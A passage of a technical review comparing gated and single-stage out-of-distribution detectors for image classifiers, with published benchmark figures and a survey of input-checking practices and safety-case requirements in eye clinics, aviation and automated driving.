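Yang and colleagues offer their chest X-ray test as an answer to this worry. The test shows that DINOv2 can separate two medical domains without further training, but it is weak evidence about poorly covered domains because colon slides are colourful and X-rays are grey. A rule based on average colour would probably separate most of them too. A harder test would keep the type of image fixed and change only its subject, for example by sending X-rays of hands to a gate for chest X-rays.

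Research on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, suggests where such tests are most needed. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) found that the model did well on several medical tasks, including outlining instruments in endoscopic video, although it was pretrained only on natural images. It did poorly on whole pathology slides, electron microscopy and PET scans, which show metabolic activity instead of anatomy. The paper suggests this is because pretraining on everyday photographs teaches a model to capture the shapes and structures of objects.

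Those tasks were classification and outlining, not OOD detection, and a model that does them poorly can still be good enough for a gate. The risk is greatest where the gate has to make fine distinctions within a poorly covered type of image. A specialised model is the obvious alternative there, but it doesn't remove the problem, as the breast slides that passed TITAN show.

### Inputs altered on purpose

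Someone can also deliberately alter a bad input to get it accepted. Detectors built on neural networks are vulnerable to this because small changes to an image can cause large changes in its features.

An attacker needs a single out-of-domain image that passes both stages. This should be harder to find when the stages use different features, since a change that makes the image look familiar to one network may not make it look familiar to the other. The advantage is probably smaller if the networks are related. One of the classifiers that Yang and colleagues tested was a fine-tuned DINOv2. It started from the same weights as the gate, so the two are more likely to respond to the same changes than a DINOv2 and a ResNet-50 are.

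The rule that miss rates multiply doesn't protect against an attacker, who searches for one of the few images that both stages accept instead of submitting images at random.

The gate also does nothing against an attacker who starts with an unknown-class input, because that input passes the gate unaltered. An attacker who wants valid inputs rejected, perhaps to disrupt a hospital, has to fool only one of the two stages, so adding a gate gives that attacker a second target.

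Yang and colleagues report results only for ordinary images, so Domain Bench does not measure how much protection two feature spaces give. A useful test would let the tester attack both stages at once. Testing each stage against attacks aimed only at the other would make the detector look safer than it is.

### Testing for shared blind spots

Measuring the second stage only on inputs that the gate has passed shows whether both stages tend to miss the same inputs. If the second stage misses 40% of all out-of-domain images but 70% of those that pass the gate, the two stages' misses overlap more than they would by chance. With a gate that misses 2%, the detector then accepts 1.4% of out-of-domain images instead of 0.8%. The published Domain Bench tables give scores only for the whole detector, so readers can't make this comparison from them.

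A good gate passes few out-of-domain images, so the second stage's miss rate on them is hard to measure precisely. If the gate misses 2% of 500 out-of-domain images, only ten reach the second stage. If the second stage misses seven of those, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Starting with about 5,000 images would leave 100 and narrow the margin of error to roughly ten points. Images from close domains are the best choice because more of them pass the gate. If there are still too few, the tester can temporarily loosen the gate and examine the images that it only just rejected, although these may differ from the ones it normally passes by mistake.

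The tester should keep separate counts for other organs, other stains and local marks, because a second stage that catches nearly all the stray kidney slides but none of the inked ones could still have a good average detection rate.

For local marks, the tester can make matched pairs, as in the Invisible Gorilla study, by adding a mark to a copy of each valid image. The tester then records how much the mark changes each stage's score. Repeating this with marks of several colours and sizes shows which ones leave both scores almost unchanged. If those marks still change the classifier's labels, the system needs a detector that examines parts of the image, because adjusting either threshold would mostly reject more valid inputs.

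## Single-stage detectors as the alternative

A gate adds a second model and a second threshold, which is worthwhile only if one score can't check for both unfamiliar domains and unknown classes well enough. The closest alternative is teacher-guided training, which uses the same DINOv2 features as the gate, but only during classifier training. Other single-stage methods change the score or average the outputs of several classifiers.

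### Teacher-guided training step by step

Yang and colleagues designed teacher-guided training to counter the collapse that training on labels tends to cause. The classifier (the student) learns to sort images into classes and, at the same time, to predict part of what a frozen DINOv2 (the teacher) computes from the same images.

1. Run the training images through DINOv2. Compute the average features $\mu_c$ of each class and the average $\mu$ of all the images.
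2. Find the class directions, which are the directions from $\mu$ to each class average.
3. Take the teacher's features $u(x)$ for each training image, subtract $\mu$, and remove everything that lies along the class directions. If $P$ is the projection onto those directions, this leaves the residual $u_{\text{dom}}(x) = (I-P)(u(x)-\mu)$.
4. Attach a small extra network, $h$, to the student's features $z$. Train it to predict the residual while the student learns the labels.
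5. After training, discard both DINOv2 and the extra network. Apply any ordinary OOD score to the student.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[1-\cos(h(z),\,u_{\text{dom}}(x))\big].$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is 0 if the prediction points in the same direction as the residual and 2 if it points in the opposite direction. The weight $\lambda$ was 1 in the main tests.

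Suppose DINOv2 gave only three numbers per image. The overall average is (0, 0, 0), tissue A averages (1, 0, 0) and tissue B averages (−1, 0, 0). The two tissues differ only in the first number, so removing the class direction from a slide with features (1.2, 0.3, −0.4) leaves the residual (0, 0.3, −0.4). If the extra network predicts (0, 0.8, −0.6), the cosine is 0.96 and the second term of the loss is 0.04.

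With six tissue classes, step 3 removes at most five of DINOv2's 384 dimensions, so most of the variation between slides remains in the target. The cosine also does not depend on the length of the residual, so the student has to predict even faint variation.

However, subtracting $\mu$ removes whatever all the slides have in common. The student therefore learns how slides of the same tissue differ from each other, for example in stain, but does not directly learn what separates a slide from an X-ray. The method should work when foreign images differ from slides along some of the directions in which slides differ from each other. In the earlier example with two measurements, the student would have to encode $x_2$ to predict the residual, which would make the X-ray detectable. If $x_2$ were exactly constant on all slides, the residual would contain no information about it.

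### How much it helped

Yang and colleagues report that, with Mahalanobis distance, a ResNet-50 student reduced the average FPR@95 over eight datasets from an ordinary classifier's 25.55% to 13.94% for out-of-domain inputs, and from 70.12% to 59.07% for unknown classes. The teacher's features alone are far better than the student on out-of-domain inputs, at 1.09%, but worse on unknown classes, at 81.21%.

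The gains may be smaller than this. The Mahalanobis results in the paper's supplementary tables fall, on average, from 22.5% to 15.6% for out-of-domain inputs and from 68.4% to 63.2% for unknown classes. On those figures, the student closes about a third of the gap to the teacher on out-of-domain inputs instead of about half.

The kNN results are also inconsistent. The text reports that the out-of-domain figure fell from 34.98% to 20.06%, but the main table gives 22.71%, which the supplementary tables support.

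The benefit of teacher-guided training varied with the dataset and the score. Mahalanobis distance improved on out-of-domain inputs for six of the eight datasets but got slightly worse on Garbage and Yoga. For unknown classes, it got slightly worse on Rock and Tissue. On Fashion, the training made the energy score much worse at detecting out-of-domain inputs, raising its figure from 15.8% to 53.7%.

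The best value of $\lambda$ can differ between detecting unknown classes and detecting out-of-domain inputs. On EuroSAT, Mahalanobis distance did best on unknown classes with $\lambda = 0.5$ (37.5%, against 43.5% with $\lambda = 1$) and best on out-of-domain inputs with $\lambda = 1$ (1.8%, against 2.8%). The designer of a single-stage detector has to choose a compromise during training and can't adjust it afterwards.

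DINOv2 students gained little. Their Mahalanobis figure for out-of-domain inputs fell only from 22.30% to 21.46%. Their kNN figure rose slightly in the text, from 28.69% to 29.09%, but fell slightly in the tables, from 31.87% to 29.99%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a DINOv2 student has little to learn from a teacher with the same architecture and starting weights. A gate helped this kind of classifier far more in the Domain Bench tests.

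### Comparison with a gate

The published averages for the two designs cover different datasets, so they can't be compared directly. On five datasets, though, the ordinary ResNet-50s in the two papers have Mahalanobis results within half a point of each other, so comparing the designs there is reasonable. The table gives FPR@95 for teacher-guided training with Mahalanobis distance and for a gate followed by kNN distance on an ordinary ResNet-50. The gated figures come from the earlier paper by Yang and colleagues. The table uses kNN for the gated design because the gated Mahalanobis results seem to contain a scoring fault.

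| Dataset | Out-of-domain, teacher-guided | Out-of-domain, gate | Unknown-class, teacher-guided | Unknown-class, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 0.7% | 0.2% | 26.4% | 41.5% |
| EuroSAT | 1.8% | 1.5% | 43.5% | 49.6% |
| Fashion | 2.7% | 1.4% | 64.4% | 77.5% |
| Food | 35.2% | 2.3% | 74.4% | 73.5% |
| Tissue | 0.9% | 0.4% | 93.5% | 92.2% |

The two designs are almost equally good at catching out-of-domain inputs on four of the five datasets, but the gate is much better on Food. The features of DINOv2, the teacher, scored 0.7% on Food, so they contained the necessary information, but the student didn't learn enough of it.

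Teacher-guided training did better on unknown classes for Colon, EuroSAT and Fashion. The Colon figure is uncertain, with a spread of 16 points across the five choices of held-out classes. These differences are between a teacher-guided network and an ordinary one, and the gate did not cause them.

A designer could therefore put a gate in front of a teacher-guided student. A gate that rejects 1% of valid slides could raise the 26.4% on Colon to at most 27.4%. On Food, a gate would catch most of the out-of-domain images that the student misses. Neither paper tests this combination, but it looks like the best way to use both methods when the designer can run two models.

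The comparison also shows when a single threshold is enough. If an operator allows 5% false rejections, a teacher-guided student with Mahalanobis distance can on average catch 95% of out-of-domain inputs on Colon, EuroSAT, Fashion and Tissue. Catching 95% on Food, Garbage, Rock and Yoga requires false rejection rates of 18% to 35%. With ordinary training, Tissue is the only one of the eight datasets that stays within the 5% limit.

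### What each design costs

| Design | Large models run on a valid image | Extra training | Thresholds | Does an alarm show the kind of problem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate and second stage | Two | None | Two | Yes, by stage |
| Teacher-guided training | One | Retrain the classifier | One | No |
| COOkeD | Two | One small layer | One | No |
| Zero-shot CLIP detector | One, if CLIP also classifies | None | One | No |

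At inference, the gate adds a pass through DINOv2 and a search of the stored features. For the 46,650 colon training images in the follow-up paper, those features take up about 72 megabytes at four bytes per number. This is a small burden for a hospital server but may be too much for a battery-powered camera. Teacher-guided training adds no computation or memory to the classifier at inference, although the designer still has to store whatever the chosen OOD score needs.

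Retraining is often the bigger obstacle. A hospital that buys a finished classifier can add a gate without the classifier's weights or labelled training data, as long as it has images from the domain and the classifier already produces a second-stage score. Teacher-guided training needs the labels and a full training run, which for the ResNet-50 means 300 passes through the data.

It also changes the classifier's predictions, whereas a gate leaves the labels of accepted images unchanged. In the follow-up tests, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 74.2% on Rock and from 52.9% to 57.8% on Food, but fell from 84.8% to 80.7% on Yoga.

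The two thresholds take more work to maintain, but they let an operator loosen the gate for a new scanner without accepting more unknown tissue from the old one. With a single score, loosening the threshold loosens both checks. An operator who only wants to know the reason for an alarm can more simply run DINOv2 on the images that the single-stage detector rejects. This would separate stray X-rays from unfamiliar tissue, but it couldn't catch X-rays that the detector had accepted.

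### Scores that use more than the class directions

Some detectors leave the classifier unchanged and score an input using both its logits and its features. Virtual-logit matching (ViM) measures how much of an image's features lies outside the main directions of the training data. It converts that amount into an extra logit and compares it with the class logits. An X-ray with unusual features can get a high out-of-distribution score even if the classifier is confident about its label.

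Relative Mahalanobis distance instead discounts shared features. It takes the usual distance to the nearest class average and subtracts the distance to the average of all training images, which cancels deviations that have little to do with class. This can help detect unknown classes, but it may also remove evidence that an image comes from another domain.

The next table compares several scores on ResNet-50 networks. The ImageNet columns show AUROC (higher is better), which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues took from the OpenOOD leaderboard. "Near" images resemble ImageNet's more than "far" images do. The last two columns show FPR@95 (lower is better), averaged over the eight single-domain datasets.

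| Score | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | Single-domain, out-of-domain | Single-domain, unknown-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE | 81.4% | 96.5% | 55.5% | 74.7% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 77.0% | 86.4% | – | – |
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0% | 85.2% | 51.3% | 73.0% |
| ViM | 72.1% | 92.7% | 26.4% | 70.1% |
| kNN distance | 71.1% | 90.2% | 35.0% | 70.3% |

On ImageNet, ViM beats relative Mahalanobis distance on far images and loses to it on near ones, as their formulas would suggest. SCALE, which rescales the network's activations before computing a score from the logits, beats them both on near and far images. On single-domain datasets, however, SCALE was the worst of the eight scores tested at detecting out-of-domain inputs. A high rank on a general leaderboard is therefore a poor reason to omit the gate from a system trained on one domain.

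Changing the classification loss is another option. Supervised contrastive learning with Mahalanobis distance did very well on some datasets, with out-of-domain figures of 0.02% on Tissue and 4.1% on Colon (lower is better). On Food, it did much worse than ordinary training, at 89.9% against 52.2%. Its average was also worse, so it isn't a safe default.

### Detectors built on CLIP

Zero-shot detectors need only the names of the classes. MCM is a simple example that works like a CLIP gate with one caption per class and uses the largest probability as its score. NegLabel adds words that are unlike the class names and counts a match with those words as evidence that the image is out-of-distribution.

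COOkeD averages the class probabilities of zero-shot CLIP and two trained classifiers, then scores an image by the entropy of that average. The entropy is high when the classifiers are unsure or disagree. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested it with a ResNet-50 on satellite images and textures, both of which CLIP handles less well than everyday objects. The table gives AUROCs for classes held out from the same dataset and for images from other datasets.

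| Detector | Satellite, held-out classes | Satellite, other datasets | Textures, held-out classes | Textures, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 71.9% | 86.8% | 61.8% | 86.9% |
| NegLabel | 65.9% | 98.5% | 55.0% | 90.7% |
| COOkeD | 92.5% | 99.3% | 79.4% | 97.9% |

NegLabel has the same weakness as frozen DINOv2 features. It catches most images that are unlike satellite images but is close to chance on unfamiliar textures. Words that differ from all the class names work well for detecting images of something else entirely, but an unfamiliar texture may be more similar to the known class names than to those words. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also tried CLIPN, which did well on cars and food in the label-blindness tests, but they couldn't reproduce its published results.

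COOkeD does both jobs well on satellite images, where it is the strongest of these single-stage alternatives. It also makes the predicted labels more accurate, which a gate can't do. On ImageNet, it raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2% to 79.8%, and from 54.4% to 66.2% when the test included images with changed style or quality.

COOkeD runs CLIP alongside the classifier, so it needs a similar amount of computation at inference to a gate. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues say that it doesn't suit applications with limited computing power. On ImageNet, with the same CLIP model as in the table, its average AUROC was 84.9%, lower than SCALE's 88.9%. None of these tests compares COOkeD with a gated detector, and good AUROCs on satellite images don't guarantee good results on pathology slides, where CLIP's captions may be less useful.

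### The "wrong questions" argument

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that better scores can't fix detectors built on supervised classifiers. A feature-based score measures whether an image's features are far from those of the training images. A logit-based score measures whether the classifier's prediction is uncertain among the known labels. Neither is the probability that the image came from a different distribution. For example, a classifier trained on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane as a cat with high confidence if the aeroplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs.

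The paper divides the failures of feature-based scores into two kinds. In the first, the network never learned the distinction that the detector needs. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. In the second, the features contain the distinction, but irrelevant directions obscure it. For networks trained on ImageNet, keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But choosing those directions required examples of the OOD data, and the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

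Logit-based scores fail because a classifier can be uncertain about an image's label even when the image is familiar. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure about them. The scores separated these valid photographs from OOD ones with an AUROC of only about 60%.

The paper also rejects the usual remedies. Combining features with logits doesn't help when neither distinguishes familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Estimating uncertainty about the model's weights works less well as the training set grows, because that uncertainty shrinks even though unfamiliar images still exist. Adding an "anything else" class works only if its training examples resemble the images that arrive later. A network trained with cups and skyscrapers in this class recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which looked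 more like its known class of porcupines. Even with the largest DINOv2, the error on a hard ImageNet test was more than 5%, because a linear classifier couldn't separate the features of some valid and OOD images.

These scores are proxies, as the paper argues, but a proxy can still be useful if it is accurate enough, as with SCALE's AUROC of 96.5% on far images. The paper overstates its case when it calls the remaining error irreducible, because it estimates the best possible performance by training a linear classifier on both valid and OOD features. A non-linear score such as kNN distance could in principle separate images that a linear classifier can't.

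One of its language tests is also doubtful as evidence about unknown classes. The detectors accepted at least 95% of the examples from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so accepting its examples is correct under the narrower definition of OOD used here.

### Whether a gate escapes the argument

A gate is itself a feature-based detector, since it measures how far an image lies from the training images. But the argument's first kind of failure comes from features trained only on the task's labels, and a DINOv2 gate doesn't use such features. Its low error rate suggests that it largely avoids this failure when the domains are as different as slides and X-rays.

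The domain check in a two-stage detector can still reject valid inputs, such as slides from a new scanner, because they differ from the training images along irrelevant directions in feature space. Valid training images alone don't show which directions to ignore.

The gate leaves the detection of unknown classes to the second stage, which still relies on a supervised classifier and still detects them poorly. But the second stage no longer has to detect X-rays and street scenes, so it can use whichever features and score work best on held-out classes. This helps because the best directions for one kind of OOD input can be harmful for another.

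A gate also avoids the loss of accuracy that training the classifier on outside images can cause. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, training the classifier to be unsure about such images reduced its accuracy on valid images with covariate shift by more than 10%. If a designer expects stray X-rays, a separate gate can learn to recognise them without changing the tissue classifier.

Teacher-guided training and COOkeD weaken the argument in another way, because they do not rely only on a network trained on the task's labels. But COOkeD's score still measures label uncertainty, so it can miss an image if all its classifiers confidently give it the same wrong label. Teacher-guided training gives the student more features, but its detector still has to measure distance without information about which features will matter.

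### When each design is the better choice

A gate is the better choice when the classifier can't be retrained, when out-of-domain inputs could be almost anything, or when staff need to know whether to check the file routing or the image itself. It is also safer for varied domains such as food photographs, where teacher-guided training still left a large out-of-domain error. The operator must be able to run a second model and keep its threshold up to date.

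Teacher-guided training is better when the designer controls the training, the device can run only one model, and the domain is fairly uniform, as with colon slides or satellite images. The designer should confirm that the chosen score has improved on held-out classes and on images from other domains. A DINOv2 classifier gains too little from teacher guidance to justify the extra training.

COOkeD suits systems that can run two models and have classes that CLIP recognises reasonably well, especially if better labels matter as much as better detection. A zero-shot detector is mainly useful when unknown classes from the same domain are a minor concern and either there is no labelled data or the list of classes changes often.

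An ordinary classifier with Mahalanobis distance may be enough if out-of-domain inputs are rare and it already catches them in tests, as it does on Tissue. If it is important to catch both out-of-domain inputs and unknown classes, the most promising design is a gate in front of a teacher-guided classifier, though a designer would have to test that combination first.

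## Gated detectors in medicine, aviation and driving

No published field study appears to compare a gated detector with a single-stage one in the same hospital, aircraft or car, so the choice between them has to be based on laboratory tests. Some working systems check an input before relying on a model's answer, but they usually check the image quality or the operating conditions rather than the input's distance from the training data.

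### Image-quality gates in eye clinics

The best-known medical gates are used in screening for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2018, detects the disease from photographs of the retina without a specialist. It first checks whether the photographs are good enough and, if not, prompts the operator to retake them. In the trial that supported the authorisation, 96.1% of participants had usable photographs. Among them, IDx-DR detected 87.2% of people with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others.

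These accuracy figures leave out people whose photographs failed the quality check. If the disease were equally common among them and nobody followed them up, the system would find about 84% of cases instead of 87%. The check is therefore safe only if those people see an eye specialist.

Google's retinopathy system rejected 21% of 1,838 images in the first six months that nurses used it in Thai clinics. Many of the rejected images were taken in poorly lit rooms. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere, which frustrated nurses who thought the eye looked healthy. The rejection rate was much higher than IDx-DR's, but the two are not directly comparable because the IDx-DR figure counts patients after repeated attempts and the Thai figure counts images. Still, the rejection rate in a well-run trial may greatly underestimate the rate in a busy clinic.

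A quality check can't replace a domain check, since a sharp picture of the wrong thing may pass it. Metadata can catch some of these mistakes. It can reveal a new device or hospital but not ink on the skin, as *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* points out. There seem to be no published figures on how often images of the wrong type reach authorised devices, or how many of them a gate stops. Without such figures, a hospital can't estimate how much it would gain from a gate against X-rays of the wrong type.

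The FDA's written conditions for IDx-DR also limit its authorised use to adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and to one named camera model. The manufacturer can't market it for other uses without further authorisation. FDA guidance documents, by contrast, are recommendations. According to the Invisible Gorilla study, recent US and EU guidance has stressed that machine-learning systems need to handle OOD inputs.

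### Written operating conditions in aviation

In aviation and driving, the written conditions a system is designed for are called its operational design domain (ODD). *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) gives altitude, lighting, weather, time of day and a permitted area as examples. An ODD is narrower than the domain a gate checks. If the domain is "photographs of runways", an ODD might add that they are taken in clear daylight from within three nautical miles.

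In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to define operating conditions for the whole system and then, in more detail, for the machine-learning component. The component's conditions are its operational design domain (ODD). EASA also wants the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD in both range and distribution.

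A range check compares a value, such as altitude, with a written limit. A distribution check measures how often values occur. For example, a landing aid designed for flights throughout the day might operate mostly at dusk one winter. Every flight could be within the limits, but the performance measured during development might no longer apply.

EASA expects range checks to be fairly simple when the inputs are a few sensor readings. They are much harder for images, because nobody can write a limit for every pixel. For images, the concept paper suggests an OOD discriminator, a learned detector like the gate. The discriminator would supplement the written conditions, because an applicant still has to define the ODD and choose training data that cover it.

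None of this machine-learning guidance is binding yet. EASA describes the concept paper as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, but may refer to it when assessing a particular project. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue for comment, which extends the guidance to systems whose human user is remote or absent.

EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that public comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to specific areas of aviation. Until then, applicants must still satisfy the existing aviation safety rules.

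### Three monitors on runway photographs

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested an ODD monitor and a learned gate together on a network that finds the runway in photographs taken during landing. Three monitors check each image in turn.

1. The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and angle with written limits. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away and roll no more than 10° to either side.
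2. The gate measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are) and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
3. After the network has run, a third monitor checks whether its internal values lie within the ranges seen when it correctly detected runways in training.

The third monitor resembles a second-stage detector, but it is meant to catch the network's mistakes, whatever their cause. Dario and colleagues argue that any monitor using the network's own features or outputs belongs in this category. An unusual feature or output could come from an unfamiliar image or from the network misreading a familiar one.

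The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were absent from training. The network made an error on 20.2% of the images, either missing the runway or marking its position too inaccurately. The table's first three numeric columns are percentages of all images, and the last is calculated from those three.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
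|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD monitor | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Gate | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Monitor after the network | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD monitor and monitor after the network | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together catch almost half of the errors, but mostly because they reject about 41% of all images. They catch errors on 9.7% of images, while rejecting the same number at random would catch errors on 8.2%. Results for images that pass all three monitors are still wrong 17.7% of the time. Adding the gate to the other two monitors discards many correct results and doesn't make the accepted ones any more reliable.

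Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors reject too many correct results for safety-critical use. They chose a very simple gate to illustrate the principle, and a gate built on DINOv2 features might do better. But the result shows that a gate can detect unusual images without detecting the images the network gets wrong.

### An ODD and a learned gate draw different boundaries

An image can meet every written condition and still differ from the training data, or break a condition and still closely resemble that data. The table gives examples of both for the runway system, assuming its training images show no snow.

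| Meets the written conditions? | Resembles the training images? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Ordinary approach in clear daylight |
| Yes | No | Clear daylight with snow around a visible runway |
| No | Yes | Roll of 11°, just over the 10° limit |
| No | No | Approach in thick fog |

Only 7,868 of the runway dataset's 12,212 training images, or 64%, fell within the ODD's position and angle limits. Dario and colleagues removed the rest before training. A gate fitted to the whole set would have learned to accept many images outside the ODD.

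A monitor may also fail to check all the written conditions. This ODD required clear daylight without fog or rain, but the dataset has no weather records, so the monitor could check only position and angle. In a second test, Dario and colleagues added fog, blur, noise or extra brightness to the images. The position data stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect these changes.

The gate detected much of the image corruption, but often by rejecting every image. With the mildest noise, the network was still right on 68% of images, but the gate rejected nearly all of them. With medium blur that imitates frosted glass, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the gate missed 85% of those errors.

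Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The monitor after the network caught only about one in seventeen of these errors, while the gate caught them all. A gate before the network is therefore most useful when the image itself is damaged, because the damage can also disrupt the features that the later monitor relies on.

### Driving

ISO 21448, a standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise in a vehicle when nothing has broken, such as a camera system misreading an unusual scene. It sorts situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers who follow it must reduce the risk from known hazards and look for unknown ones. An ODD monitor suits known conditions that the system can't handle, such as heavy rain or a certain type of road. An OOD detector is one possible defence against situations that nobody listed. The standard is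 voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and it does not prescribe a two-stage detector.

*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a kangaroo, which is unlikely to appear in training data from city streets. A network may mislabel the kangaroo or ignore it. A self-driving car may encounter one while within its operational design domain (ODD), in daylight on a dry road in a permitted area. If the car then drives out of that area onto a similar street, it leaves the ODD, but its camera images still resemble the training data.

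A whole-image gate would probably miss a kangaroo or a sofa on the road, so a car needs a detector that works on individual objects or pixels. A gate is better suited to faults that affect the whole image, such as a dirty lens.

UN Regulation No. 157, which is binding in countries that have adopted it, requires an automated lane keeping system to recognise when its operating conditions are no longer met and ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must begin a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop, normally at least ten seconds after the request. These duties concern operating conditions and failures, and they don't require the system to compare its inputs with its training data.

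A driver may need more warning than an OOD detector can provide. SelfOracle, a monitor published in 2020, learns to reconstruct camera images from normal driving and treats a poor reconstruction as a warning. In a simulator, it predicted 77% of failures up to six seconds in advance. That might be enough time for the car to brake, but it is less than the ten seconds allowed for the driver to respond.

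### What should follow a rejection

The right response depends on why the system rejected the input and how long it can wait. The next table lists suggested responses for medicine, aviation and driving.

| Reason for rejection | Clinic | Landing aid | Automated car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor image | Retake it, then refer the patient | Ignore the image and use other sensors | Slow down and use other sensors |
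| Written condition broken | Use another test or a specialist | Alert the pilots and stop using the aid | Ask the driver to take over, or stop |
| Unfamiliar image within the written conditions | Send it to a specialist | Use an independent position estimate | Slow down and keep clear of the unknown object |

EASA makes a similar distinction in its concept paper. If an input is outside the component's ODD but the whole system is still within its operating conditions, other functions should keep delivering the intended behaviour. If the whole system is outside its operating conditions, it can't perform its task and needs alerts and procedures that keep the operation safe.

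Retaking an image helps only if the problem is likely to change between attempts. A second photograph may avoid a blink or a shaky hand, but a second scan on an unfamiliar scanner will have the same unfamiliar colours. Repeated attempts also give bad images more chances to pass. If each bad photograph has a 10% chance of passing and the attempts are independent, there is a 27% chance that at least one of three will pass. A clinic should therefore limit the number of attempts and then refer the patient.

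Sending an image to a person works only if that person has time to look at it and has more information than the model. A pathologist can order another stain or examine the original slide, but a driver who looks up from a book has only seconds to understand what is happening on the road.

When the gate rejects an image, a simpler controller is often the only quick alternative. In a car, this controller might stay in the lane and brake using radar. It should not rely on the camera that caused the rejection, since a dirty lens could disable both controllers. The designer also has to show that the simpler controller can take over safely at any speed or position where the gate might reject an image.

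### Why a moving vehicle tolerates fewer rejections

A car is still moving when its gate rejects an image, whereas a clinic can set a rejected slide aside. A car also takes far more images. If a gate falsely rejects 1% of valid inputs, a laboratory that processes 200 slides a day will have about two false rejections a day, while a camera that takes 30 images a second will have about 1,080 an hour. The gate would itself be dangerous if each false rejection made the car brake.

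The system can wait for several rejections in a row before it responds. Successive images are nearly identical, so low sun or a shadow that causes one false rejection will probably cause many. Three in a row will therefore probably occur more often than the once every nine hours or so expected if errors were independent. Waiting longer reduces these false alarms but delays the response to real problems. At 108 km/h, a car travels 3 metres during three images and 30 metres if the system waits a full second.

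Landing allows somewhat more time. At a typical airliner's approach speed of 70 metres a second, the aircraft crosses the range of distances in the runway ODD in about 77 seconds. A position estimate that combines several sensors can tolerate a few rejected images in a row, but not a long run of them. If a long run occurs close to the ground, the pilots may have to abandon the landing, which is usually safe but uses extra fuel and time. A designer should therefore measure how many images are rejected in a row as well as the share rejected overall.

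### What a safety case must show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The amount of evidence should depend on the consequences of an error. In a 2026 paper for international discussion, EASA argues that the effort should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI system. On this principle, a pathology gate needs less evidence if a pathologist checks every label than if the classifier's labels go straight to patients.

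In its concept paper, EASA also says it will initially reject machine-learning components at the two highest assurance levels for airborne systems, which cover functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. Adding a gate doesn't exempt an applicant from this limit.

The designer needs the rates of false rejections and misses for each stage and for the whole detector, with the second stage measured on inputs that the gate has passed. The safety case should also give the error rate among accepted inputs, since people will rely on those. In the runway test, the share of all images with undetected errors fell from 20.2% to 10.5%, but the error rate among accepted images fell only to 17.7%.

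Showing that a detector has a very low miss rate takes a lot of testing. If a detector catches all of 300 independent OOD inputs, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that it misses at most one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 inputs without a miss. Two stages can reduce the number of test inputs needed if one is shown to miss at most 1% of OOD inputs and the other at most 0.1% of those the first misses. The test inputs must also represent what the system will encounter, and showing that they do is harder than calculating how many are needed.

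EASA asks applicants who rely on independent components to check that their errors are uncorrelated. In a rough check of the runway results, the three monitors together missed errors on 10.5% of images, close to the roughly 10.0% expected if they caught errors independently. But more than half of the network's errors still got past all three, because each monitor alone misses over three quarters of them. With medium frosted blur, the gate and the monitor after the network also failed almost independently, yet together they missed 71% of the network's errors.

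**Response time.** The system has to detect the problem, choose a response and complete it before harm occurs. The gate and the classifier can run in parallel, with the system withholding the result until the gate has finished. The delay is then only as long as the slower model takes, instead of the sum of both. The designer should measure the slowest cases as well as the average, since a car may need the answer just when its computer is busiest.

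The safety case should compare the expected number of rejections with the number that staff can review. If a detector rejects 40 slides a day and the laboratory's pathologists have time to review 30, the backlog will reach 300 after 30 days. An urgent case could then wait 10 days behind false alarms. The hospital needs a rule for handling such a backlog, such as sending all slides through the usual manual process, and should not loosen the threshold just to clear the queue.

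In its concept paper, EASA asks applicants to record the results of monitoring, along with enough data to reconstruct the system's inputs and outputs before and during a deviation. Operators use these records to check day-to-day safety, developers use them to look for changes in the inputs, and investigators use them to explain accidents. Airborne systems need to store the accident data in memory that can survive a crash.

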